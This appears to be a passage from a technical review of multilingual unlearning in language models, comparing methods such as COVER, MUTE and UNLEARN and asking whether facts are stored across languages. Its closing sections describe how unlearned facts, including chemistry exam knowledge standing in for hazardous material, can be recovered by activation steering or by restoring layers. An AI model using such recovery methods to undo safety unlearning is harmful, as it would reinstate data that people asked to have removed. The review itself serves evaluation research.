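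Lu and Koehn planted the news themselves, so they knew which language the model had learned it in. When that language is unknown, they propose translating the unwanted text into many languages and measuring the model's perplexity on each version. Perplexity should be unusually low for the version in the language the model learned from.

This worked well on whole articles. A model trained on German false news had a perplexity of 1.2 on the German articles, 45 percent lower than the 2.2 of the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama 3. A model trained on Armenian false news had a perplexity of 1.1 on the Armenian articles, 68 percent lower than the ordinary model's 3.4. In both trained models, perplexity fell by no more than 31 percent in any other language.

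On questions and answers about the same news, this test would have led a developer to pick the wrong language. The German-trained model's perplexity was about half that of the ordinary Llama 3 on the German questions and answers, but about a quarter on the Armenian ones (3.9 compared with 16.0), although it had never seen the false news in Armenian.

The test therefore seems to need text close to what the model was trained on. Such text was easy to supply here because the planted articles were machine translations of English ones, and translating the English again gives almost the same text. A real German news story would rarely match a translation so closely. If the person requesting deletion can supply the original German page, the developer already knows the language without running the test.

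A developer who is unsure which language to include can use several candidate languages. Lu and Koehn say that larger mixtures also work if they contain English and the language in which the information was planted, though they give no figures. Including every candidate is manageable for a private person mentioned on a few web pages, but for a famous novelist there could be dozens.

### Choosing languages under a budget

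A developer who cannot translate every request into dozens of languages has to choose which languages to use. Skow and colleagues call this problem language-budgeted unlearning. The goal is to pick a fixed number of source languages so that as little of the targeted knowledge as possible survives in the rest. The choice makes a large difference when three of six languages are used as sources. The table gives the percentage of residual access in the other three, and each range covers the three model families.

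| The six languages | Best three | Average of all 20 choices | Worst three |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Chinese | 31–46 | 41–54 | 53–62 |
| English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali, Swahili | 29–34 | 40–49 | 59–66 |
| English, German, Indonesian, Swahili, Turkish, Vietnamese | 20–29 | 25–35 | 30–47 |

Even the best choice of languages for the forget set leaves 20 to 46 percent of the learned advantage in the languages left out. The six languages in Latin script leave the least, which fits the evidence that forgetting spreads more easily within a script.

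Finding the best three of the six languages by trial would take 20 unlearning runs per request and a translation of the forget set into each language. Skow and colleagues propose COVER, a method that instead predicts a good choice from harmless questions in the retain set. It compares the model's internal activations for these questions across translations into all the candidate languages.

Let $a_{s,t}(i,j)$ be the similarity between the activations for question $i$ in language $s$ and question $j$ in language $t$, averaged over the model's layers. For each pair of languages, COVER computes how much closer a question is to its own translation than to the most similar unrelated question, averaged over $n$ questions:

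$$M_{s \to t} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_{s,t}(i,i) - \max_{j \neq i} a_{s,t}(i,j)\right)$$

A high value means that the model represents the same question in a similar and distinctive way in both languages, so unlearning in $s$ should have more effect in $t$. The simplest version of the method then scores a set $S$ of source languages by how well its best member covers each language in the held-out set $T$:

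$$C(S) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\max_{s \in S} M_{s \to t}$$

It picks the set with the highest score. The full version of COVER replaces this score with a weighted sum of six features, such as the coverage of the worst-covered language. Skow and colleagues fitted the weights to 180 earlier results, each averaged over five training orders. COVER therefore needs no trial runs for a new request, but building it took about 900 runs.

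They tested COVER on two new forget sets with the six languages in the table's second row. Compared with the average choice of three languages, COVER lowered residual access in the languages left out by a relative 7.8 to 27.3 percent. The largest reduction was from 39 to 29 percent, with Tiny Aya, and the smallest was from 49 to 45 percent, with Llama. The Llama reduction of 3.8 points had a standard deviation of 6.9 over the five training orders, so it may be due to chance. In the same case, reusing the best set from an earlier request lowered residual access by 11 points.

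For Tiny Aya and Qwen, the simple score chose the same languages as the full version, so the fitted weights made no difference. They did help in a test with documents from LUME, another unlearning benchmark, where the full version lowered Qwen's residual access by 8.7 points and the simple score lowered it by 1.6. That test covered one forget set and two training runs.

### Why the three best languages can make a poor set

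The three languages that leave the least access elsewhere when tested alone may not make the best set, because they may all reduce access in the same languages. Suppose Spanish and French each have a margin $M$ of 0.3 for Italian and 0.1 for Korean, while Japanese has 0.05 for Italian and 0.3 for Korean. Japanese is the weakest of the three alone, with an average of 0.175 against 0.2. But Spanish and French together still score only 0.2, while Spanish and Japanese score 0.3.

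The measured results follow this pattern. Japanese was the worst single source language for Tiny Aya and Qwen in the first row of the table, but in one full set of runs it was part of the best three-language combination for all three models. Qwen's three best single languages, English, Spanish and Chinese, formed its worst combination.

Part of this comes from how Skow and colleagues average residual access. They include only the languages outside the forget set, so adding Japanese to the set removes it from the average. If unlearning in other languages has little effect on access in Japanese, the average then falls even if nothing changes in the remaining languages. A figure that covers all six languages, including those in the forget set, is more useful for a deletion request.

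Skow and colleagues also report the share of written answers that disclosed the fact in full. With Llama, it was 32.4 percent for the three strongest single languages, 28.5 percent for three control sets and 25.7 percent for COVER's choice. With Tiny Aya, it was 29.8 percent for the strongest languages and 25.6 percent for COVER's choice, and with Qwen both were at 25.2 percent. COVER's choice therefore reduced disclosure in two of the three models, but about a quarter of the answers still disclosed the fact in full.

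Another option is to give some source languages more weight in the forget loss. Skow and colleagues based the weights on how similar the changes to the model would be when training on harmless text in different languages. With English, Arabic and Japanese as sources, this lowered full disclosure in Qwen from 34.3 to 29.6 percent. When they swapped the Arabic and Japanese weights as a control, full disclosure was 30.9 percent, so most of the gain did not depend on matching those weights to the right languages. In Llama, disclosure fell from 31.8 to 26.3 percent, but the share of gibberish answers rose from 6 to 18 percent.

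### Human-translated news

Most of these tests use invented facts and machine translation. The exception is a set of 100 real news documents translated by humans into eight languages. COVER's gains were much smaller on this set. When the prompt came from the start of a document, residual access in the languages left out fell by 6.1 percent for Tiny Aya and 2.6 percent for Qwen, relative to the average choice. When it came from the middle, the reductions were 2.0 and 0.9 percent.

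For document beginnings, the corresponding reductions were 4.6 points in Tiny Aya and 2.3 in Qwen. These figures imply that the average choice of languages left about 75 percent of the learned advantage in Tiny Aya and 89 percent in Qwen, and that COVER would have lowered those shares only to about 71 and 87 percent. Longer texts may be harder to unlearn across languages than short answers, or human translations may differ more from one another than machine translations do. The experiment does not separate these explanations. COVER also made the models' text about retained documents match the originals less closely than the average choice did, especially for Tiny Aya.

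### The cost of using every language

If choosing three languages leaves this much behind, a developer might prefer to use them all. Skow and colleagues argue against this on the ground that it does more damage to retained facts and to the model's writing in other languages. They tested it on the nine models that had learned TOFU in six languages, with these average results:

| Languages in the forget set | Answers that disclose the fact in full | Gibberish answers | Loss of probability on retained facts |
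|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 12.9 points |
| Best three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 10.5 points |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 13.0 points |

Leakage was lowest when the forget set used all six languages, and some of the remaining 13.7 percent may be correct guesses that a reference model would also make. The clearest drawback is gibberish, which was more than five times as common as with English alone. This gibberish appeared in answers to questions about the forgotten authors, though. A model that produces nonsense when asked about Carmen Montenegro is unpleasant to use and may reveal that something was removed, but it can still write normally about other things.

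The evidence of damage to retained facts is weaker. Unlearning in all six languages damaged them about as much as unlearning in English alone. It did more damage than unlearning in the best three, but Skow and colleagues chose those three partly because they did little damage, so the comparison favours them. The main reasons not to use all six are therefore gibberish and the cost of translation. Damage might grow with dozens of source languages, especially since larger forget sets already cause trouble. But the largest mixture in these experiments, Lu and Koehn's, had twenty languages, and the model had not learned the facts in any of them.

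## Does targeting what the languages share close the gap?

Two methods, MUTE and UNLEARN, are designed to remove a fact from the parts of a model that all its languages use, so that forgetting also reaches languages outside the forget set. Both did very well in their inventors' tests, but no outside team seems to have tested either. MUTE cut scores on the unlearned material almost to zero in seven languages after training on three, though the model probably suppressed the material rather than losing it. In some tests, layers that MUTE's selection rule rejects worked as well as the one it chose. UNLEARN carried forgetting from English to Spanish and Italian, but less well to Hindi and Chinese.

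### How MUTE chooses a layer

MUTE (Multilingual Unlearning via Targeted Erasure) comes from *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, the study in which Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu used chemistry exam questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. It relies on the hypothesis that a model's middle layers process meanings shared across its languages, so changing one suitable middle layer should affect a fact in every language.

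MUTE looks for such a layer with two measurements. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, tests whether a layer arranges the same questions in the same way in two languages. The engineer records the layer's activations for a set of translated questions, with one row per question, and subtracts the average row. If $A$ and $B$ are the resulting matrices for English and Hindi, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert A^\top B\rVert^2}{\lVert A^\top A\rVert\,\lVert B^\top B\rVert}$$

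where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the questions form the same pattern in both languages, apart from overall scale and rotation. Ignoring rotation is a weakness here. English and Hindi activations could form identical patterns while pointing in different directions, and an edit aimed at the English directions would then miss the Hindi ones.

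The Linguistic Regions Development Score, or LRDS, covers part of this weakness by checking whether activations cluster by language. It uses pairs of questions $a$ and $b$ with different content and compares their average similarity within a language and between languages:

$$\text{LRDS} = \mathbb{E}\left[\cos(a,b) \mid \text{same language}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\cos(a,b) \mid \text{different languages}\right]$$

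A value near zero means that two unrelated questions are no more alike for being in the same language.

A layer qualifies if its CKA is above the average for the model's layers and its LRDS is at most $\alpha$ times the lowest value in the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, layers 8 to 23 qualify. For RMU and SimNPO, Li and colleagues train only layer 9, the earliest qualifying layer where CKA is close to its peak.

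The rule leaves room for judgement. Li and colleagues recommend plotting the two measurements and choosing $\alpha$ to fit the curves, and their values range from 1.5 for Qwen2.5 to 4.4 for BLOOM. They also adapted SLUG, a method that makes one large update to a single layer. Their formula for SLUG selects the deepest qualifying layer, which would be layer 23 in Llama, but they used layer 20.

### What happened at each depth

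After Llama 3.1 learned the exam questions in seven languages, Li and colleagues used RMU, which scrambles activations, to unlearn the chemistry questions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. They ran it separately at five depths with the same settings. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The held-out languages are German, French, Hindi and Italian.

| Layer trained | Chemistry, source languages | Chemistry, held-out languages | History and law, source languages | History and law, held-out languages |
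|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 78.0 | 72.5 | 69.3 | 51.5 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 47.3 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 61.7 | 31.8 |
| 9 (MUTE's choice) | 1.7 | 1.0 | 65.3 | 46.8 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.3 | 49.8 |
| 30 | 77.3 | 71.5 | 69.3 | 51.5 |

Training layer 2 removed the chemistry answers but ruined the model's performance in the held-out languages, with German accuracy on history and law falling from 58 to 1 percent. Training layer 30 changed almost nothing. Training layer 9 reduced chemistry accuracy to 2 percent or less in all seven languages while preserving most of the accuracy on history and law. Layer 16 did slightly better on both measures. The results hardly changed when Li and colleagues used German, French and Italian as the source languages instead.

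This is much better than the results for ordinary forget sets in three of six languages, even though the model had learned the material in every language in both cases.

Li and colleagues attribute MUTE's results to the choice of layer, and compare it with gradient ascent on all layers in the same three languages. At a high learning rate, gradient ascent lowered average chemistry accuracy to 1 percent, but accuracy on history and law was only 20 percent, compared with 55 percent for MUTE. A lower rate preserved history and law but left chemistry at 56 percent. Gradient ascent has no retain term, while RMU trains on the retain set throughout, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of editing one layer from that of retain data. Running RMU or SimNPO on all layers with the same retain set would isolate the effect of editing one layer.

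They argue that editing layer 30 fails because the model has already retrieved the answer by that depth. But RMU is supposed to turn the activations at layer 30 into noise, and only two layers follow it. If training had succeeded, the model could hardly have kept its English score of 86 percent. The result suggests that training barely changed the activations, so it is weak evidence about where the model stores chemistry. Li and colleagues had tuned the settings at the target layer. They say that layer 30 still failed with other learning rates, retention strengths and training lengths, but they give no figures.

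### Does the layer explain the result?

Their other experiments give weaker support to the selection rule. The next table shows average accuracy over all tested languages, again in percent.

| Model and method | Layer trained | Does the layer qualify? | Chemistry | History and law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, SimNPO | None | – | 74.9 | 59.1 |
| | 2 | No | 0.7 | 55.3 |
| | 3 | No | 0.6 | 60.4 |
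| | 9 | Yes (chosen) | 0.0 | 58.6 |
| | 18 | Yes | 4.0 | 57.7 |
| | 30 | No | 68.9 | 58.1 |
| Qwen2.5, RMU | None | – | 42.6 | 14.8 |
| | 2 | No | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| | 12 | No | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| | 19 | Yes (chosen) | 15.8 | 13.3 |
| | 23 | Yes | 33.7 | 14.0 |
| BLOOM, RMU | None | – | 14.3 | 7.8 |
| | 2 | No | 0.4 | 6.0 |
| | 5 | Yes (chosen) | 0.0 | 6.4 |
| | 15 | Yes | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| | 29 | No | 12.9 | 7.9 |

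SimNPO worked almost as well at layer 2 as at layer 9, and at layer 3 it preserved slightly more knowledge of history and law than at either, though neither early layer qualifies. Since SimNPO changed layer 2 without ruining the held-out languages, the collapse at that layer seems to come from scrambling activations so early.

In Qwen2.5, the rule picked a poor layer. Training the chosen layer, 19, left chemistry accuracy at 15.8 percent, while training layer 12, which the rule excludes, reduced it to 1.6 percent and lowered scores on history and law by 1.6 points. Training layer 23 left chemistry accuracy at 33.7 percent. Li and colleagues call that layer "deep" and treat its failure as support for their account, but it lies inside the region their rule selects.

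Qwen and BLOOM also started with low scores on history and law. BLOOM answered only 7.8 percent of those questions correctly before unlearning, so its score could not fall much, and the chosen layer beat layer 2 by less than half a point on each measure. SLUG did poorly in Llama even at its target layer, with 35 percent left on chemistry and 31 percent on history and law.

The best-supported finding is that training a single late layer did not work with these settings. RMU also seriously damaged Llama and Qwen when applied at layer 2. A middle layer may be a sensible place to start with RMU, but CKA and LRDS did not reliably identify the best one.

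### Did the model lose the chemistry?

The chemistry scores after unlearning are suspiciously low. The pretrained Llama averaged 6 percent on the questions before Li and colleagues trained it on them. It averaged 1 percent after RMU at layer 9 and got none right after RMU at layer 16. In most of the MUTE runs where unlearning worked well, the final accuracy was lower than the pretrained model's.

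Even the pretrained model is too weak a standard. The questions have four options, so random choices would be right 25 percent of the time. The pretrained model probably scored lower because it often failed to answer in the expected form. A proper reference model would be trained on the history and law questions but not the chemistry ones. It would learn the form of the answers and could then guess in chemistry or use knowledge from pretraining, so it would probably score at least 25 percent. A model that scores 1 percent is behaving differently from one that was never trained on the chemistry questions. Its chemistry answers are probably being suppressed, so that it fails to give a usable answer to those questions.

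Li and colleagues use the logit lens to argue that the knowledge was erased. The lens converts a middle layer's activations into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last one. After training at layer 9, the lens probability of the correct chemistry answer fell from 29.4 to 1.5 percent in English and from 25.4 to 1.2 percent in Hindi. The probabilities for history and law answers hardly changed.

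But RMU trains the model to push exactly these activations towards a random direction, so the lens would show a low probability afterwards whether or not the weights still encoded the chemistry knowledge. The readings also fell below their levels in the pretrained model, which were 23.0 percent in English and 21.9 percent in Hindi, close to an even split between four options. If the model had lost only what it learned from the chemistry questions, the readings should have returned to about those levels.

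MUTE also leaves 31 of Llama's 32 layers unchanged, so whatever those layers stored about chemistry is still in their weights. Anyone who has the original layer 9 can put it back and recover the answers. A better test of erasure would be to retrain the unlearned model on a few of the chemistry questions and check whether the answers to the others come back quickly.

The choice of subjects may explain why the effect crossed languages so easily. Chemistry questions differ from history and law questions in obvious ways, and formulas such as H₂O look much the same in German and Hindi. RMU could have taught the model to scramble anything that resembles chemistry. Li and colleagues did not test whether physics or biology survived. TOFU has no such difference in subject, since the authors to forget and the authors to keep are the same kind of people. When Skow and colleagues used RMU to unlearn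 TOFU facts in one language, much more of the knowledge remained in other languages. However, they stopped each run at a set amount of forgetting, whereas Li and colleagues trained for a fixed 500 steps.

Blocking a whole topic in every language could still be useful for hazardous knowledge if attackers cannot access the weights. It is a poor fit for a request to delete one person's data, because the model must still answer similar questions about other people.

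### How UNLEARN removes facts

*UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2024) presents UNLEARN, a three-step method for removing whole skills, such as solving mathematical word problems, by subtracting from a model's weights.

First, the engineer trains an extra matrix $T$ for each layer on the material to forget. A weight matrix in a large model has thousands of rows and columns, but $T$ must be the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one:

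$$T = FG$$

If the narrow side has width $k$, $T$ can affect the layer's output in only $k$ directions. These directions span the subspace, or low-dimensional part of the weight space, that the method associates with the material. Lizzo and Heck first used a width of 16, then found that 4 worked about as well.

Some of these directions also serve knowledge that the model should keep. A sentence about Carmen Montenegro uses the same grammar as a sentence about any other novelist. In the second step, the engineer therefore trains another matrix on retained material and removes the overlap. From each direction $v$ in $T$, the method subtracts the part that lies along the retained directions $u_j$:

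$$v' = v - \sum_j \frac{v \cdot u_j}{u_j \cdot u_j}\,u_j$$

If $v$ is (3, 4) and the only retained direction is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The last step is to build a new matrix $T'$ from these adjusted directions and subtract it from the weights, which gives $W' = W - T'$.

In the original tests on Llama 2 70B, removing word problems with the second step cut the word-problem score from 0.48 to 0.09, while plain arithmetic fell only from 0.99 to 0.96. Without the second step, arithmetic fell to 0.63. The method failed when Lizzo and Heck tried to remove arithmetic and keep word problems, because arithmetic fell only to 0.83. They suggest that word problems use everything that arithmetic uses, so separating the two leaves little to subtract. A fact could survive for the same reason if the facts to keep use all the directions that it uses.

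### UNLEARN against other methods

In January 2026, Lizzo and Heck applied UNLEARN to their translations of TOFU. The models had to forget 10 percent of the authors. The table shows results for Spanish questions after unlearning in English. Each cell gives utility followed by TOFU's forget quality. Utility combines nine scores for what the model should still be able to do. Forget quality is a p-value, and a value above 0.1 is a pass. KL minimization is gradient ascent with a penalty for changing predictions on retained text, and FLAT needs only the data to be forgotten.

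| Method | Llama 3 | Mixtral | Aya 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.59; 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.54; 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.52; 3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| DPO | 0.05; 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.02; 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.02; 4 × 10⁻²² |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00; 8 × 10⁻²² | 0.00; 5 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.00; 7 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| KL minimization | 0.05; 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.00; 8 × 10⁻²⁹ | 0.00; 8 × 10⁻²³ |
| Gradient difference | 0.05; 4 × 10⁻²² | 0.06; 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.06; 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
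| NPO | 0.09; 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.06; 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.05; 7 × 10⁻²¹ |
| FLAT | 0.42; 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.30; 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.23; 5 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| UNLEARN | 0.51; 0.197 | 0.45; 0.241 | 0.42; 0.248 |

UNLEARN is the only method that passes, and it kept 81 to 86 percent of the models' utility in Spanish. The study's abstract calls this "minimal degradation", which understates a loss of 14 to 19 percent. The abstract also says that most methods fail outside the training language "even when utility remains high", but in these multilingual models, every method except FLAT and UNLEARN reduced Spanish utility to below 0.1.

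Most of the competing methods had already failed in English, so most rows of the table provide little evidence about leakage. FLAT came closest to passing in English, with p-values of 0.07 to 0.08, followed by NPO with 0.03 to 0.06. The other methods' p-values were all below 10⁻¹³.

FLAT is the most useful comparison because it nearly passed in English and did little damage there. In Llama 3, the p-values imply that FLAT narrowed the largest gap between the unlearned model's distribution and the reference model's from about 29 to 9 percentage points in English, but only from 27 to 26 in Spanish. UNLEARN narrowed it to 7 points in English and 8 in Spanish. On this measure, only UNLEARN's forgetting carried over to Spanish.

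The poor results of the other methods may partly reflect how Lizzo and Heck ran them. In their tests, gradient difference left Llama's utility at 0.59 in English but 0.05 in Spanish. Xiang and colleagues saw far milder damage to retained facts in Turkish after unlearning in English. However, *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* reports severe damage in one test, where unlearning in Arabic with NPO left a score of 0.60 on retained facts in Arabic and an average of 0.03 in other languages.

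The figures for UNLEARN also differ between tables. For Mixtral in English, two tables in the January study give a utility of 0.551 and a forget quality of 0.334, while a third gives 0.574 and 0.215. Mixtral's forget quality in Spanish is 0.241 in one table and 0.177 in another. All of these values pass, so the verdict doesn't change, but small differences between p-values in the study deserve little weight.

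### Hindi, Chinese and joint unlearning

UNLEARN worked less well in Hindi and Chinese, the two languages with non-Latin scripts. There were narrow failures after unlearning in English, and Aya 23 also lost 35 percent of its utility in Hindi and 46 percent in Chinese. Unlearning in Spanish or Italian failed more clearly in Hindi, with p-values below 0.004 in both Llama 3 and Aya 23.

Hindi and Chinese were also weak source languages. In Llama 3, unlearning in Hindi narrowed the gap for Italian questions from about 31 to 19 percentage points, while unlearning in English narrowed it to 7. In Aya, unlearning in Chinese narrowed the Italian gap only from 33 to 28 points. The shared directions UNLEARN finds therefore depend on the language it starts from. Those it finds from Chinese examples seem to matter little for Italian.

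Lizzo and Heck also unlearned the facts jointly in every language but one, then tested the language they had left out. They treat romanised Hindi and romanised Chinese as separate languages, so when Hindi was left out, the forget set presumably still included the same Hindi sentences in Latin letters. The table compares forget quality for some of these tests.

| Model | Tested language | Unlearned in English | Unlearned in its romanised form | Joint unlearning | Unlearned in the tested language |
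|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Hindi | 0.085 | 0.085 or 0.285 | 0.123 | 0.188 |
| Aya 23 | Hindi | 0.040 | 0.178 | 0.201 | 0.194 |
| Aya 23 | Chinese | 0.046 | 0.116 | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Magistral | Chinese | 0.021 | 0.127 | 0.141 | 0.181 |
| Aya 23 | Spanish | 0.248 | – | 0.165 | 0.272 |

Joint unlearning turned all four failures in Hindi and Chinese into passes. But for Aya and Magistral, the romanised form alone did almost as well, so the other languages may have added little. A developer who has the Hindi sentences in Latin letters could also produce them in Devanagari, so this is a weak test of a language entirely missing from the forget set.

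Lizzo and Heck say that joint unlearning improved on unlearning in one language for every held-out language. Their Spanish result for Aya contradicts this, since unlearning in English alone scored higher (0.248) than joint unlearning (0.165). Both scores pass, and the difference may be noise.

### Removing the shared and the separate parts

In the most direct test of the idea behind UNLEARN, Lizzo and Heck found the subspace for the facts to be forgotten in each language. They split these subspaces into a part that all the languages share and a remainder for each language, then removed each part separately to compare the effects.

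Removing the shared part made the model pass the forgetting test in every language. Removing the part specific to one language produced high forget quality mainly in that language, with a modest loss of utility, and barely affected the others. If this holds up, a developer could choose whether a model forgets a fact in every language or only one. Forgetting in one language would suit a rights holder who controls only the French translation of a novel.

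The study's descriptions of the damage conflict. Its abstract says that removing the shared part "harms all languages", but the experiment section says that all languages kept strong utility. The abstract may mean that the fact disappears in every language. Lizzo and Heck chart the results but give no figures in the text, so the size of the effects is hard to judge. A control that removes an equal number of unrelated directions would make the comparison more convincing.

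To find what the languages share, Lizzo and Heck needed the forget facts in all of them, so their method does not give developers a way to avoid translation. The experiment is still evidence about how a model stores facts.

### Who has tested these methods?

Lizzo and Heck invented UNLEARN, have filed a US patent application on it, and ran all the multilingual tests of it described here, so their follow-up papers are not independent checks. In *QR-Erase*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) speed up the method and restrict its edits to the layers where $T$ is largest. With this restriction, UNLEARN's forget quality for Llama 3 in Spanish rose from 0.197 to 0.218, and its utility rose from 0.51 to 0.53. The results labelled "Hindi" repeat the January study's figures for romanised Hindi, so they do not show that the restriction helps with Devanagari, where UNLEARN had failed.

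In October 2026, Lizzo and Heck drew a more cautious conclusion from the January results. They argue that passing TOFU's test in one language is not enough to show that information is inaccessible, and that tests should include paraphrases, other scripts and deliberate attacks. They also say that the cross-lingual failures they found with UNLEARN may differ in size with other methods.

The inventors of MUTE likewise evaluated their own method. Hwang and colleagues cite both MUTE and UNLEARN in μ²-Bench but tested neither. Skow and colleagues tested RMU and SimNPO, two of the methods that MUTE adapts, but do not report using MUTE's rule for choosing a layer. Their experiment with six learning languages would make a good test of both MUTE and UNLEARN. Each method would unlearn the same authors in three of the languages and stop at the same amount of forgetting, and the resulting models would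 then answer questions about those authors in the other three.

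## Is the fact stored once for all languages?

A multilingual model probably stores part of a fact in a form that its languages share, but needs separate parts for each language to recognise the question and write the answer. Common unlearning methods seem mostly to block the answer and leave much of the fact in the model. The main weakness in this account is that the best evidence for shared storage concerns words and facts that appeared many times in pretraining, while most unlearning experiments use facts learned in a few rounds of fine-tuning.

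### Three hypotheses

The simplest possibility is that the model stores the genre of Carmen Montenegro's novels once and can retrieve it from a question in any language. Alternatively, the model could keep a separate copy for each language in which it learned the fact. A mixed hypothesis is that the model stores the fact once but uses different parts of the network in each language to retrieve it and to write the answer.

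| Hypothesis | If the model learned the fact only in English | If it learned the fact in English and Hindi, then unlearned it in English |
|---|---|---|
| One shared store | It answers about as well in Hindi as in English | The fact disappears in Hindi too |
| Separate copies | It cannot answer in Hindi | The Hindi answer survives |
| Mixed | It may understand the Hindi question but fail to write the answer in Hindi | The Hindi answer survives if training changed only the English parts, and disappears if training changed the store |

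The earlier results do not fit well with a single store shared by all languages. Facts spread poorly to answers in other languages, and when models had learned facts in six languages, those facts mostly survived unlearning in one.

Separate copies would explain the six-language result, but not an experiment by Xiang and colleagues. They taught Qwen2.5-7B the TOFU facts in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, after which it scored 100 out of 100 on Chinese questions about the authors it would later be made to forget. Unlearning in English, German or Russian alone lowered that score by 7 or 8 points, but unlearning in all three together lowered it by 68 ± 18 points. An independent Chinese copy should have survived, because none of the unlearning examples were in Chinese. The Chinese score on retained authors fell by only 1 point, so general damage does not explain the drop.

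The joint run used three times as many forget examples, so the model probably trained for longer. The effect was also weaker in Gemma2-9B, where the joint run lowered the Chinese score by 34 points and the three separate runs lowered it by 26 in total. A model that learns in three languages to refuse questions about two people might also refuse in Chinese without losing any facts. But it must still link the Chinese questions to the same people, so at least that link would have to be shared across languages.

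The mixed hypothesis can fit almost any amount of leakage, depending on which part of the model the unlearning changed, so it is hard to refute by asking questions in different languages. But it does make two more specific predictions. First, a model should do better when it may answer in the language in which it learned the fact. Second, if unlearning changed only the language-specific parts, the fact should still be in the model, and intervening on the model's internal activations might recover it.

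### Answering in the learning language

Xiang and colleagues tested the first prediction on Qwen models that had each learned the facts in one language. They asked questions in the other four languages and added an instruction to reply in the language in which the model had learned the facts. For German questions about facts learned in English, the instruction raised the score from 11 to about 72 points. The model could already retrieve many of the answers from the German questions, and had failed mainly at giving them in German.

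That gain is by far the largest of the 20 they measured. The next largest was 33 points, and the average was 20. Adding the gains to the original scores gives the following ranges:

| Learned in | Score in that language | Questions in other languages, answered in the question's language | Questions in other languages, answered in the learning language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 10–15 | 37–72 |
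| German | 90 | 7–16 | 21–49 |
| Turkish | 99 | 5–11 | 21–44 |
| Russian | 95 | 5–13 | 14–32 |
| Chinese | 82 | 4–14 | 16–26 |

The instruction helped in every case, as the mixed hypothesis predicts. But writing the answer is clearly not the only obstacle. Even when a model could reply in the language it had learned the facts in, it scored much lower than it did on questions asked in that language. With facts learned in Chinese, it never scored above 26. For some questions in other languages, the model apparently failed to retrieve the fact at all, perhaps because it did not connect "Carmen Montenegro" with the name in Chinese characters. Low scores could also result from a model ignoring the instruction.

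These gains have a correlation of 0.50 with the spread of unlearning. Xiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses the same internal representations for questions in both languages, and that unlearning disrupts them.

The correlation explains only a quarter of the variation, however. The pair with the 61-point gain, German questions about facts learned in English, lost only 17 points after unlearning in German. English questions about facts learned in Turkish gained 33 points and lost 55 after unlearning in English. The correlation falls to about 0.4 if we exclude either the four pairs in which the model learned the facts in Chinese or the four in which English is the source language. A shared script could increase both the gains and the losses by making names easier to recognise, so the correlation does not establish that unlearning damages a shared store.

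### Where unlearning changes the model

To see where unlearning acts, Xiang and colleagues recorded Qwen's activations at the last token of each question. They compared these activations layer by layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

Before unlearning, an English question and its translation produced similar activations through most of the model. The activations diverged in the late layers, where output in different languages is prepared, and diverged less when both answers had to be in English. Unlearning in English hardly changed this pattern in the early and middle layers. Each question's activations also stayed close to their pre-unlearning values through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, then moved away. Chinese was a partial exception, with somewhat larger changes in earlier layers.

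Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning leaves the shared representation of meaning largely intact and acts mainly on the layers that produce language. This is plausible, but the measurements could miss an earlier change. Training could alter the weights of every layer, and because each layer adds to what the previous layers pass on, a small change in the middle layers can grow into a large difference in activations near the end.

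The choice of the last token matters too, because a model may look up facts about Montenegro while processing her name, several words before the end of the question. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) found that information about the subject of a question reaches the last token mainly in the later layers. Damage to what the model retrieves at the name could therefore go undetected at the last token until those layers.

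High similarity is also weak evidence that a fact is present. Even unrelated questions had high cosine similarity, and Xiang and colleagues warn that the measure does not show whether the model retrieves the same fact.

They also note that the unlearned model's activations stayed far from those of the original Qwen, which had never seen TOFU, and take this as a sign that knowledge remains. But the unlearned model was supposed to keep what it had learned about 198 other authors. A reference model trained on only those authors would probably differ from the original Qwen too, so the difference is weak evidence that the model still knows about the two authors it unlearned.

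### Bringing the facts back

The steering experiment is much stronger evidence. Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations while it answers, without changing its weights. Xiang and colleagues measured the average change in activations from unlearning other authors in English, then reversed that change in the model that had unlearned the test authors. The model again gave many of the answers it had stopped giving. The best settings restored about 50 percent of the lost score in Qwen and about 90 percent in Gemma.

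The study calls this a single direction, though it has one vector per layer. Vectors from English questions also restored some of the lost answers in the other four languages, especially Chinese. Vectors from Chinese questions worked about as well in Qwen, with recovery ranging from 38 percent in Russian to 68 percent in English.

These results are for DPO, which trains the model to answer "I don't know", so reversing its effect might only remove those refusals. But steering also worked on Gemma after unlearning with gradient ascent and NPO, which do not teach refusals. The best recovery in each language ranged from 42 to 81 percent after gradient ascent and from 51 to 69 percent after NPO.

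As a control, Xiang and colleagues replaced the vectors with random ones of the same size. These produced much smaller and less consistent gains, so most of the recovery depended on the direction of the original vectors. They attribute the gains from random vectors to large random disturbances partly diluting the effect of unlearning.

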